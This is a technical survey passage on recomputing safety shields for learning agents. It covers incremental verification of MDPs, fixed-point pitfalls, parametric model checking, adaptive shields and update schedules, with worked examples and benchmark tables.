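Repair is always worth using if dangers are only added, since the entire series of repairs takes about as long as one full solution. If dangers are also removed, whether repair is worthwhile depends on how much of the winning region changes. Solving from scratch is better if an update affects most of the model, or if the model is so small that a full solution takes a fraction of a second. A system that updates only every 1,000 episodes may add and remove so many dangers at once that little of the previous solution can be reused.

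Repair also requires the states of the old and new models to correspond. Waga and colleagues learn a new state machine from their recordings at each update, and one of its states may combine parts of several old ones. In that case, the old counters and ranks can't be carried over to the new state.

It is hard to predict how long lifting will take, but a system can limit the delay by stopping once lifting has taken as long as a full solution normally does, then solving the game from scratch. At worst, the update then takes about twice as long as a full solution. In the slowest case that Sağlam and colleagues measured, this rule would have cut the time from 373 seconds to about 243.

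## How can safety probabilities be updated without checking the whole model again?

A winning region changes only when a successor appears or disappears. Risks change much more often, because every new observation changes an estimated probability and may change the risk of every state from which the agent can reach that transition. All other states keep their old risks, so a system can save work by finding the affected states and updating only those. The published methods mostly deal with safety without a time limit.

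### One component at a time

Without a horizon, the risk r(s) of a state is the smallest achievable probability of ever crashing, and the step count drops out of the earlier formula:

r(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′).

Value iteration sets all the unknown risks to 0, then applies this formula to every state repeatedly until the numbers hardly change. It needs many sweeps because of loops, where a state's risk depends on itself.

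A strongly connected component is a largest possible set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that leaves a component can't come back, because the states it visited in between would then belong to that component too. The risks in a component therefore depend only on that component and those the agent may enter later. Solving the components from last to first means that the later risks are already final when they are needed. Ordinary value iteration instead keeps recalculating the risks of early states while the later risks they depend on are still changing.

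Suppose a warehouse robot passes through a hall, a corridor and a ramp, with no way back. Each area is a single state with one action:

| Area | Stays | Moves to next area | Reaches the exit | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.2 | – | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The ramp's risk r satisfies r = 0.2r + 0.02, so r = 0.025. The corridor's risk is then 0.1 · 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.005, and the hall's is (0.49 · 0.005 + 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.0249.

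*Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, 2011) uses this order to limit the work after an update:

1. Go through the components from last to first. Mark a component if one of its probabilities has changed or if it leads directly to a marked component.
2. Keep the old values in all unmarked components.
3. Solve the marked components in the same order. Skip a component if its own probabilities are unchanged and the values of all the states it leads to have moved by less than a small number ε.

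Suppose new data raise the hall's crash probability to 0.02 and lower the probability of moving on to 0.48. The algorithm marks only the hall, whose risk rises to 0.0448. A later update raises the ramp's crash probability to 0.024. The algorithm then marks all three areas, because the hall leads to the corridor and the corridor leads to the ramp. The ramp's risk rises from 0.025 to 0.03, which is enough that the corridor must be solved again. The corridor's risk rises only from 0.005 to 0.006, so with a very coarse ε of 0.002 the algorithm skips the hall.

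The hall's correct risk is now 0.0458, but the stored value is 0.0448. The error is below ε because a risk is an average of successor risks, or the smallest of several such averages, so it can't change by more than the successor risks do. A shield can allow for the error by comparing stored risks with θ − ε instead of θ.

That bound covers only one update. If the corridor's risk rises by slightly less than ε each time, the algorithm may skip recomputing the hall at every update while the error grows. With an ε of 0.0001, the error could reach about 0.01 after a hundred updates, a fifth of a tolerated risk of 0.05. A learning system should therefore compare the current inputs with those it used when it last solved the component, rather than with those from the previous update.

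### Three changes in two million states

Kwiatkowska and her co-authors tested the algorithm in an extension of PRISM. They made a few large changes to each model by picking three states at random and altering one action in each. For each altered action, they halved the probability of every successor except one and assigned the remaining probability to that one. The times below exclude the search for components, which the system does not have to repeat.

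| Model | States | Full solution (s) | Update (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, largest version | 2,288,771 | 191 | 24.2 |
| Wireless network, largest version | 1,295,218 | 16.4 | 0.9 |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 2,259,817 | 30.9 | 14.0 |
| Consensus, 2 processes, K = 12 | 24,678 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| Consensus, 2 processes, K = 16 | 32,486 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

(Zeroconf is a protocol for assigning network addresses, consensus is a randomised algorithm by which several processes reach agreement, and K is a parameter of that algorithm.)

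The last two rows come from versions of the same model, yet one update was almost 180 times faster than a full solution and the other saved no time. The random choice of states probably explains this. A change near the start of a run affects few components, while one near the end, or in a component that takes most of the computation, can mean recomputing nearly everything. The paper describes the incremental version as always faster, but its figures for K = 16 contradict this.

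Separate processor cores can solve components that don't depend on each other. This made full solutions up to about 2.5 times faster on four cores, but it could make a small update much slower. In one consensus model, the update took 0.2 seconds on one core and 14.7 seconds in parallel. Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues improved the parallel version and the order in which value iteration visits states in *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. Incremental updates were then, on average, more than ten times as fast as their fastest full method, again with three altered states per model.

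Both papers compute the largest probability of reaching a target, but the method adapts to the smallest probability of a crash, which a shield needs. The method requires that no transition appear or vanish. The models of Brorholt and colleagues meet this condition, but a model that lists only observed successors does not. If new data show that the robot can slide from the ramp back into the corridor, the two areas become one component and the old order of the components no longer holds. Finding the components again takes time proportional to the size of the model. For the largest Zeroconf model, this took 27.4 seconds, longer than the update itself.

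### Reusing decisions instead of numbers

*Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) handles changes to the model's structure by reusing the old policy. Policy iteration starts with an arbitrary action in each state, calculates the resulting risks, switches to a less risky action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. After an update, the system starts with the old optimal action in states that exist in both models and still offer the same choices, and with an arbitrary action elsewhere.

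The tests changed parameters of a model's description, such as the number of messages a device sends before claiming an address. Each figure below is the total for a series of models:

| Series | Verification from an arbitrary policy (s) | Verification from the old policy (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 10 to 20 messages, 60,000 hosts | 9,333.9 | 4,218.4 |
| Zeroconf, 1 to 5 messages, 60,000 hosts | 49.7 | 50.9 |
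| Consensus, 4 processes | 1,029.1 | 666.5 |
| FireWire, longest deadlines | 174 | 181.6 |

With the old policy reused, verification took a little less than half the time at best, and in two series it was slightly slower. Model construction sped up more. For a model based on flight software for Mars rovers, construction time fell from 4,375.7 to 358.3 seconds, because the program re-evaluated the model's description only in states that the new parameter could affect. A shielding system that already stores its transitions as counts has no description to re-evaluate, so it would benefit mainly from the changes to verification.

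Reusing a policy can save work beyond choosing a starting point. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) points out that if the old policy stays optimal, the changes may also leave part of the model unaffected, so the old risks remain correct there.

An old policy also gives a shield upper bounds on the smallest achievable risk, because the agent could follow that policy in the new model, and the smallest achievable risk can be no higher than the risk it produces there. Once the system has evaluated the old policy, the shield can safely use these bounds while the search for a better policy continues.

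### When old numbers confirm themselves

The 2011 algorithm keeps old values only in components that it skips or that the change can't affect, and restarts the others from 0. Without a time limit, continuing from the old risks everywhere can produce a wrong answer that further iteration never corrects.

In the toy model after the slip, "hold" in C crashes with probability 0.02 and "go" with 0.1. Holding forever makes a crash certain, so the lowest possible risk in C is 0.1, from choosing "go". Suppose the recorded slip was a sensor fault and "hold" always leads back to C. The agent can then stay in C forever, and the risk is 0. Value iteration that starts from the old risk still assigns 0.1 to "go", and it also assigns 0.1 to "hold" because "hold" leads back to C. The minimum therefore stays at 0.1. Policy iteration that starts from "go" also stays at 0.1. With a tolerated risk of 0.05, the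 shield would keep the agent out of a safe state.

The number 0.1 satisfies the risk equation, which makes it a fixed point, but it is not the actual risk. The correct risks are the smallest solution of the equations, so any other fixed point overstates the risk and makes this kind of shield too strict.

If the requirement is instead to reach a target before any unsafe state, as it is for Galesloot and colleagues, the same error is dangerous. Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, and early data suggest that leaving them reaches the target with probability 0.96. Later data lower this to 0.90. Each state can still lead to the other, where the stored probability is 0.96, so both states keep that value after the update. A shield that tolerates a failure probability of 0.05 would still let the agent in. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues,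 2025) describes the same effect with rewards, where a pair of states keeps an early estimate of 3 after better data have lowered the correct value to 2.

Restarting value iteration from 0 avoids wrong fixed points but throws away the old numbers. For crash probabilities, a better safeguard is to find all the states with a risk of exactly 0 and hold them at 0. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard result that the equations then have only one solution. Value iteration therefore converges to that solution from any starting values. The zero-risk states are the winning region of the safety game, so a system that repairs this region after each update can safely start from its old risks. In the toy model, the repair puts C back in the region, which sets its risk to 0.

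When the aim is to reach a target, holding the zero states fixed is not enough, so solvers usually also merge each set of states in which the agent can remain forever into a single state. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors do this before they start.

Chatterjee and colleagues also check tables of upper bounds with essentially the same test as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which requires that applying the formula once does not raise any number. If a table passed this test before an update, only the states whose own probabilities have changed need checking afterwards, because the formula gives the same result as before in all the others. Rounding errors can make a good table fail, so their implementation can round upwards when it computes upper bounds.

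If the old table passes, further sweeps can only lower its numbers, and every intermediate table passes too. The system can then stop the calculation at any time and use the result, which it can't safely do when the sweeps start from 0.

### Old solutions of interval MDPs

The same ideas apply to a robust shield, but an old risk value that is too high can take very long to correct. Suppose an agent has a single action in some state, and the action either keeps it there or moves it to a state with a risk of 0.3. Given the data, the probability of leaving could be anything from 10⁻⁸, the minimum that Brorholt and colleagues use in their PAC intervals, to 0.1. The agent eventually leaves, so the true risk is 0.3. If an older table lists 0.5, however, the worst case for the next sweep is the smallest possible chance of leaving. The value then falls by only 2 × 10⁻⁹ per sweep, so a program that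 stops when changes are small would stop at once, with the risk still listed at almost 0.5.

In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid such premature stops by computing a lower and an upper bound on every value, so the remaining error is known at any time. Their main guarantees hold only when the list of successors is known and just the probabilities are uncertain. They point out that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl use stopping rules for interval MDPs that do not guarantee a correct answer. This problem does not affect the shields of Brorholt and colleagues, which use a fixed horizon and therefore a fixed number of sweeps.

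Recent research on interval MDPs has focused more on solving a single model well than on updating the solution when the model changes. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first identifies the states where the agent surely loses or almost surely wins, then starts the lower bounds of all other states at 0 and their upper bounds at 1. An old table that passes the check could provide the starting upper bounds instead. The prototype of Meggendorfer and colleagues solves models with a million states in under a minute, so reusing an old table may be unnecessary for large models.

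Baldan and colleagues propose a method that needs neither restarts nor graph analysis. After the nth sweep, it multiplies all the values by a factor such as 1 − 1/n. This gradually shrinks values that depend only on themselves, and the factor's effect fades as n grows. They prove that the values converge to the correct ones from any starting values, even if the system re-estimates the MDP between sweeps, provided the estimates never include a transition that doesn't exist.

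The guarantee holds only in the limit, which is a serious weakness because a shield that uses the estimates too early can badly underestimate the danger. For example, a state whose only action crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays put has a true risk of 1. If the method starts from this correct value at n = 2, its estimate falls to 0.17 within ten sweeps, then rises to 0.57 after 100 sweeps and 0.95 after 1,000.

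### A fixed horizon

With a horizon of h steps, no risk can depend on its own old value, because each risk r(s, k) depends only on risks with one step fewer to go. An incremental computation needs more memory than a full one, though, because it has to store a value for every state and every number of remaining steps, not just the results of the previous sweep. For the earlier example of 100,000 states, an automaton with 22 states and a horizon of 100, this takes about 1.8 gigabytes.

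A change affects a state only if the agent can reach the altered action from that state and take it within h steps. A state that is d steps away needs new values only for k > d. Suppose one cell changes on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid where the agent moves one cell at a time. With a horizon of 15, the update reaches 421 cells and recalculates 2,255 of 15 million stored risks. With a horizon of 100, it reaches 19,801 cells and recalculates about 667,000 of 100 million. The update can stop earlier wherever a recalculated risk equals the old one, for example because another action was already less risky.

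On a small map, a long horizon removes this advantage. Any two cells in an open 20 × 20 grid are at most 38 moves apart, so with a horizon of 100 a single change can affect every cell.

### Many small changes

The methods above save the most computation when an update alters few probabilities, but learning usually alters many. When Brorholt and colleagues update their shield, nearly every action the policy uses will have new counts. Components help little in a gridworld where the agent can go back the way it came, because almost the whole grid forms one component. In the crossroads environment, the roads run in one direction, so each step can be its own component, but a single episode produces new data along an entire road.

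Sharing data between similar places further increases the number of changes to the model. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) studies models in which several transitions depend on the same unknown parameter. If one slip probability applies to every cell of a floor, each new observation improves the estimate for all the cells but also changes their transition probabilities.

Late in training, however, the changes are small even if they are numerous, because a few more tries hardly move an estimate based on thousands. The old risks are then a good starting point for recomputing a shield without a horizon. If each sweep of value iteration halves the error, starting from an error of 0.001 instead of 1 only reduces the sweeps needed to reach one in a million from 20 to 10. The reduction is proportionally larger for a less exact target, such as 0.0001, where the sweeps fall from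 14 to 4. A shield can tolerate an error of this size if its table contains upper bounds, since the uncertainty in the data is usually much larger.

The system can also spread the work out by updating only some states at a time. Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions* that their method still converges with these partial updates, as long as the time between complete passes doesn't grow too quickly. They also extend the method to stochastic games, which include robust shielding problems. On 50 random games with 30 states each, updating one randomly chosen state at a time was about as fast as updating all of them together, for the same total number of updates. Choosing the states the agent visits most often might work better, but the experiments didn't test this.

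With a fixed horizon, a good starting point does not reduce the number of sweeps, so if most probabilities have changed, the system has to calculate all h stages again. It can instead evaluate only the old best action for each state and stage. This gives safe upper bounds and, with five actions per state, takes about a fifth of the time. There is little reason to do this for models as small as those of Brorholt and colleagues, because at the speeds assumed earlier, 100 sweeps over 2,000 states with interval probabilities take less than a tenth of a second.

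## Can the shield be solved once for every model the data might support?

Reusing old results saves little when an update changes most of the probabilities. An alternative is to do the hard part of the computation once, before training, for every model that learning might produce. Each update then only has to pick out or fill in the right answer.

### A formula instead of a number

Parametric model checking treats the unknown probabilities as symbols and computes the risk as a formula in those symbols. It suits Markov chains, which are MDPs with only one action per state.

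Suppose "hold" is the only action in C and crashes with an unknown probability p at each step. The agent survives ten steps with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. At a tolerated risk of 0.05, the shield permits "hold" if

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ ≤ 0.05, which means p ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.0051.

A robust shield puts the upper confidence bound on p into this formula. If successive updates lower the bound from 0.02 to 0.008 and then to 0.004, the ten-step risk falls from 18.3% to 7.7% and then to 3.9%, so the shield allows "hold" only after the last update. Each update requires only comparing the bound with 0.0051, not solving the model again.

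Without a time limit, the formula also has to account for loops. A standard method, state elimination, removes the states one at a time. When it removes a state e, it replaces every route from s through e to t with a direct transition:

new P(s, t) = P(s, t) + P(s, e) · P(e, t) / (1 − P(e, e)).

The division accounts for the steps the agent may spend in e before moving on.

In the warehouse example, let x be the unknown crash probability on the ramp. The robot stays on the ramp with probability 0.2, so removing the ramp gives the corridor a direct crash probability of 0.1 · x / 0.8 = 0.125x. Removing the corridor then raises the hall's direct crash probability from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.49 · 0.125x / 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.1225x. Because the robot stays in the hall with probability 0.5, the total risk is twice this, or 0.02 + 0.245x. For x = 0.02 the formula gives 0.0249, the value found earlier, and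 the risk stays within 0.05 as long as x is at most about 0.122.

### How large the formula gets

According to *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), the computation needed for such a formula is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of parameters. If a robot has to pass n hazards with different crash probabilities x₁, …, xₙ, its chance of survival is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplying this out gives 2ⁿ terms, or over a million for 20 hazards.

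Large models with few distinct terms are manageable. Jansen and colleagues report computing a formula of 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds for a circuit of unreliable gates with about 300,000 states. A network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters produced about 7.5 million terms in about 400 seconds. *Parametric Markov Chains* (Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein, 2017) improved on existing programs with a form of Gaussian elimination that avoids fractions in its intermediate results. This method seems to help most in densely connected models, and state elimination is faster in most other cases.

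A gridworld with a separate slip probability for every cell can have thousands of parameters, which is too many for a formula. If the whole grid has the same floor, one slip probability may be enough.

A new successor changes the formula itself, but not necessarily all of it. In *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, Gainer, Hahn and Schewe put the states whose transitions are likely to change at the end of the elimination order, so only the last few eliminations need repeating after a change. In the warehouse, a new door in the hall would leave the results for the ramp and the corridor intact.

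Gainer, Hahn and Schewe tested this method on the Zeroconf protocol, increasing the number of checks per address from 1 to 200. Each additional check adds one state. The total number of arithmetic operations over the series grew linearly with the number of checks, whereas it grew quadratically when each model was solved from scratch. The savings were smaller for a model of clocks synchronising in a network, where dense connections spread each change widely. The method covers only Markov chains, and they left MDPs to future work.

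### A separate formula for every policy

MDPs are harder because each policy has its own formula. Suppose C has its second action back, and "go" crashes with probability q and otherwise leads to D, which is safe forever. An agent that starts with "hold" has two sensible plans for ten steps: keep holding, or hold once and then go. (Holding longer before going only adds risk.) The risk of "hold" is therefore

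the smaller of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p and q are both 0.02, holding throughout has a risk of 18.3%, but leaving after one step has a risk of 4%, so the shield permits "hold" even though p is far above 0.0051. That threshold applies only if q is above about 0.045, because "go" is then too risky to offset a higher p.

*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) relies on the classical result that, without a time limit, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal. The lowest risk is therefore the minimum of finitely many formulas, one for each such policy. But a model with 20 states and two actions in each has 2²⁰ such policies, more than a million. *SEA-PARAM* (2017) calls each policy's formula a "wave" and the whole collection the "sea". A fixed horizon makes the collection larger, since the best action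 can also depend on how many steps remain.

Leaving a minimum in the expression at every state and step avoids listing the policies, but evaluating that expression is the same work as recomputing the shield. Storing formulas for a few promising policies takes less computation. The smallest of their risks is never below the true minimum, so the shield stays safe but may be too strict.

### Checking a whole region at once

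Data give a range for each parameter, and a robust shield needs the worst value of the formula over those ranges. Checking only the ends of each range can miss that value. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an outcome requires three events in a row, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q. Suppose the outcome is a crash, p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and q lies between 0.6 and 0.7. With q = 0.7, the crash probability p(1 − p)q is 0.147 at p = 0.3 and 0.168 at p = 0.6, but 0.175 at p = 0.5.

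Parameter lifting finds a safe bound without a formula. It lets p take a different value in each state, which turns the chain into an interval model that ordinary methods can solve. In the example, it uses p = 0.6 for the first event and p = 0.3 for the second, which gives a bound of 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. The method never gives a bound that is too low, though this one is too high.

If the limit is 0.2, the check is inconclusive, so the algorithm splits the region. For p between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound is 0.196, which is under the limit, so that part needs no further splitting. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the bound is 0.252, so the algorithm has to split that part again. It needs at least six checks in total.

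The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the dependencies between states matter little. Heck and colleagues handle more parameters by first merging steps that share a parameter. In the example, the first two events become one with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25, and a single check gives the exact maximum of 0.175. In one benchmark, their program handled 100 parameters within two seconds, but without the merging it reached the one-hour limit with five parameters.

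Region checking extends to MDPs, where it produces a game in which an adversary picks the extreme parameter values. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) uses such a game to check requirements with a time limit, the kind a shield with a fixed horizon would need.

A shielding system could therefore divide the possible models into regions before training and compute a robust shield for each. After an update, it would look up the regions that overlap the current confidence set and permit only the actions that all their shields permit. If the confidence set contains the true model, so does one of those regions, and every permitted action keeps the risk within the tolerated level. Dividing each parameter into ten ranges would require 1,000 shields for three parameters and ten billion for ten. The stored shields would also be somewhat stricter than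 one computed for the exact confidence set.

### An envelope proved safe for a family of models

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes the shield as a control envelope, a set of inequalities with adjustable bounds, and proves once that it is safe whenever the bounds are correct. The method needs no stored tables and handles continuous motion and unknown functions. The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control physical systems.

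One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. A train at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s and its brakes provide 1 m/s², but a downhill slope can reduce this by up to 0.5 m/s². The shield has to use a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², so the stopping distance is 400 metres.

Now suppose the slope's effect is known to change by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre, and measurements put it at no more than 0.05 at the train's position. Over the next 400 metres it can't exceed 0.05 + 400 · 0.0005 = 0.25. The braking rate is therefore at least 0.75, and the train can stop within 267 metres. The shield can let it accelerate for longer. (The full condition adds the distance covered before the next decision.)

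Updating this shield means putting a new number into an inequality. The expert must also prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The system replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter, which has the same effect as intersecting confidence intervals.

Each statistical estimate uses up part of an error budget ε. Once the budget runs out, the system makes no further estimates from measurements, but the agent can continue under the existing bounds. A learned policy may decide how to allocate the budget and weight the measurements, but it has no access to the measured values, so it can't pick the most favourable ones. Feng and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the environment fits the specification.

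They compared this adaptive shield with a fixed one that never updates its bounds and with an unshielded agent:

| Task | Reward: unshielded | Reward: fixed shield | Reward: adaptive shield | Training crashes: unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
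| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shielded agent crashed in training or testing, but a few thousand episodes are too few to test a risk limit of one in ten million per episode, so the assurance of safety comes from the proof. The rewards are clearer evidence of what adaptation achieves. In the bridge task, the robot could learn to cross the river only if its shield could be updated with the bridge's location. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

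### Shields for new requirements

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) prepares for changes in the safety requirement. The robot sees only a small square around itself and discovers obstacles as it moves. If the square has 20 × 20 cells, computing a separate shield for every arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations. Corsi and colleagues instead compute only 400 shields, one per cell, each for the case where that cell is the only obstacle in the square.

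At run time, the system takes the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave some states with no action. At a fork where "left" leads to one obstacle and "right" to another, each shield forbids one direction, so no action remains. The system therefore runs the deletion procedure on the remaining actions, which removes the fork and every action that might lead there. This is faster than starting from the full model because the shields have already removed many actions.

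Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid model. It also detects traps that only several obstacles together create. The earlier method, which combined separate results for several opponents, could miss these traps.

On the coarsest of three grids, building the model took 2 minutes 12 seconds and computing the shields took one minute. On the finest, these took 9 minutes 35 seconds and 9 minutes 25 seconds. In 70 random navigation tasks, combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times faster than solving from scratch, with the largest gain on the finest grid. But the robot's time step is only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to act before the new shield was ready.

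The safety proof assumes that obstacles don't move. It also relies on treating everything beyond the visible square as unsafe and on keeping the old shield until a new one covers the robot's position. The simulated robot never crashed, but it sometimes got stuck.

This method adapts to new requirements but not to a new model. All the shields depend on the same model of the robot's motion, so if the robot skids further than that model allows, all of them are out of date. Some model changes can be handled as new requirements. After the slip in the toy model, adding the requirement "avoid C" would produce the correct shield. But once later data show that "go" is safe in C and "hold" is not, no list of states to avoid can express the difference, so the designers would have to either ban C altogether or permit "hold" in C.

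### Outside the prepared family

If a slip has an outcome that no symbol in the precomputed formula represents, the formula omits it and still produces a plausible risk, so the result gives no sign of the error. A system that rebuilds its model from observed successor states would include that outcome at the first update after observing it.

Formulas can also fail when a transition disappears. If "hold" is the only action in C and there is no time limit, state elimination gives a risk of p / (1 − (1 − p)) = p/p, which is 1 for every positive p. If the recorded slip was a sensor fault, p and the true risk are both 0, but the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Standard parameter lifting therefore requires the same transitions to exist throughout a region. The version by Heck and colleagues removes this restriction.

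In the train example, if the slope's effect can change by 0.002 m/s² per metre, four times the assumed limit, the train needs 299 metres to stop in the worst case and overshoots by 32 metres. If the designers had included such tracks in the family of models, the shield would still have had to allow 400 metres for stopping after the same measurement, because the slope could reach its maximum effect within the stopping distance. A wider family is less likely to exclude the real environment, but it makes the shield stricter.

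The system therefore needs a separate check that new observations still fit the family, and a cautious fallback for when they don't.

### How many updates before preparation pays

Preparation saves computing time once the number of updates exceeds

preparation time / (time for a full recomputation − time for a prepared update).

The circuit formula took 90 seconds to compute. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100 sweeps over the model's 400,000 transitions would take 0.4 seconds, so the formula saves time after about 225 updates. For the robot on the finest grid, both methods need the grid model, and computing the shields for all the cells takes another 565 seconds. If solving from scratch takes five seconds and combining shields takes one, computing them in advance saves time after about 141 steps. The robot reaches that number quickly because its surroundings change as it moves.

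Heck and colleagues checked a family of 65,536 variants of a power-management controller together in 0.62 seconds. Checking them individually took 698.51 seconds, or about 0.011 seconds each, so the joint check saves time if learning would require checking more than about 58 variants.

At the other extreme, Brorholt and colleagues' learning system makes only about ten updates in 10,000 episodes, and its models are quick to solve.

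Solving in advance can be worthwhile even with few updates if an answer is needed immediately. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) gives limited time as the reason for interest in parametric methods for running systems. For example, the controller of a train approaching a stop signal can evaluate an inequality but may not have time to solve a new model.

Preparation in Feng and colleagues' approach mostly takes expert time. Of the 32 proof tasks in their case studies, 27 needed little or no human help, and the others take an experienced user less than an hour. Writing the models and finding the right inequalities takes additional time. They know of no earlier method that could handle the unknown slope or the intruder aircraft, so the realistic alternative in those tasks is the fixed shield, which yielded about a third less reward.

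## When should the shield be recomputed?

A system can recompute its shield at fixed intervals, after a certain amount of new data, or when a particular event occurs, such as a transition the model had ruled out. More frequent updates do not always produce a better shield, even when each one takes only a fraction of a second.

### Fixed intervals

Brorholt and colleagues update the shield every u episodes, regardless of the data. In a run of 10,000 episodes, u = 250 gives 40 shields and u = 2,000 gives five, counting the initial shield. The table shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 runs for each setting.

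| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
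| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

(For u = 1,000, some percentages differ by 0.1 from those given earlier, because the paper's own tables differ.)

No single update interval was best in every task. In the aircraft task, unsafe episodes fell from 12.9% to 7.0% as updates became rarer, and the reward hardly changed. Frequent updates were also worse in antlion, for both safety and reward. In gravity, updating every 250 episodes produced a policy that never crashed but had a negative reward. Updating every 2,000 episodes gave the highest reward, but 8.2% of episodes were unsafe, well above the tolerated 5%. In sinkholes, the reward was highest with updates every 500 episodes, and in crossroads the interval made no difference.

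Surprisingly, a shield based on more recent data can be less safe, probably because u also determines how long the agent explores before the first update. Until then, the robust shield mostly uses its fallback, which leaves the agent fairly free. In the aircraft task, 250 episodes are at most 5,000 steps, or about three for each of the 1,665 states. A shield computed from so little data tends to keep the agent on the first tolerable route it found. A longer delay gives the agent more time to find a better one. In gravity, the same freedom may lead the agent to the later checkpoints, which give higher rewards but are riskier.

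The agent also has to adapt its policy to each new shield. After the final update, it has only 250 episodes to do so at u = 250, compared with 2,000 at u = 2,000, so some of the difference may reflect unfinished learning. Delaying the first update to episode 2,000 and then updating every 250 episodes could separate these effects, but the experiment did not include such a schedule.

### Waiting until the data have doubled

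A fixed interval does not account for how much has been learned since the last update. Early in training, 1,000 episodes may multiply the data on an action many times over, while later they hardly change its estimate. UCRL2, the algorithm presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), instead recomputes its policy based on how much data it has collected since the last update.

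UCRL2 computes a policy rather than a shield. It finds the most favourable model that the data still allow and follows the best policy for that model. It recomputes the policy when the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last computation, or when the agent tries an action in a state for the first time.

The number of recomputations grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Suppose the agent has tried action a in state s a total of N(s, a) times. The first try triggered one recomputation. Each later recomputation that this pair triggered doubled its count, so K doublings require at least 2ᴷ tries, and K is at most log₂ N(s, a). With S states, A actions and T steps, there are SA pairs, whose counts add up to T. Because the logarithm flattens out, the total is largest when all the counts are equal, at T/(SA) each. When T is much larger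 than SA, the number of computations, including the initial one, is therefore at most

1 + SA · (1 + log₂(T/(SA))).

Jaksch and colleagues state a slightly looser bound, SA · log₂(8T/(SA)). For 400 states, four actions and a million steps, their bound is about 19,700 and the tighter one is about 16,500.

Even the lower figure means one recomputation about every 60 steps. The bound grows slowly with training time, since a thousand times as many steps would only double it, but it grows almost in proportion to the size of the model. The actual number of recomputations is much smaller if the agent keeps to a few routes. An agent that used only 40 of the 1,600 pairs would trigger at most about 625.

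A simpler rule recomputes whenever the total number of steps has doubled. It needs only about 20 updates in a million steps, the last of them at step 524,288. But it can leave the shield out of date about a rarely tried action. Suppose the agent has tried an action ten times without a crash by step 524,288, and five of the next ten tries end in a crash. UCRL2's rule would trigger a recomputation by the twentieth try. Under the simpler rule, the next update would be due at step 1,048,576, after training has ended. A compromise is to recompute when the count for any state-action pair has doubled, but at most once per episode.

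Jaksch and colleagues designed their rule to limit regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

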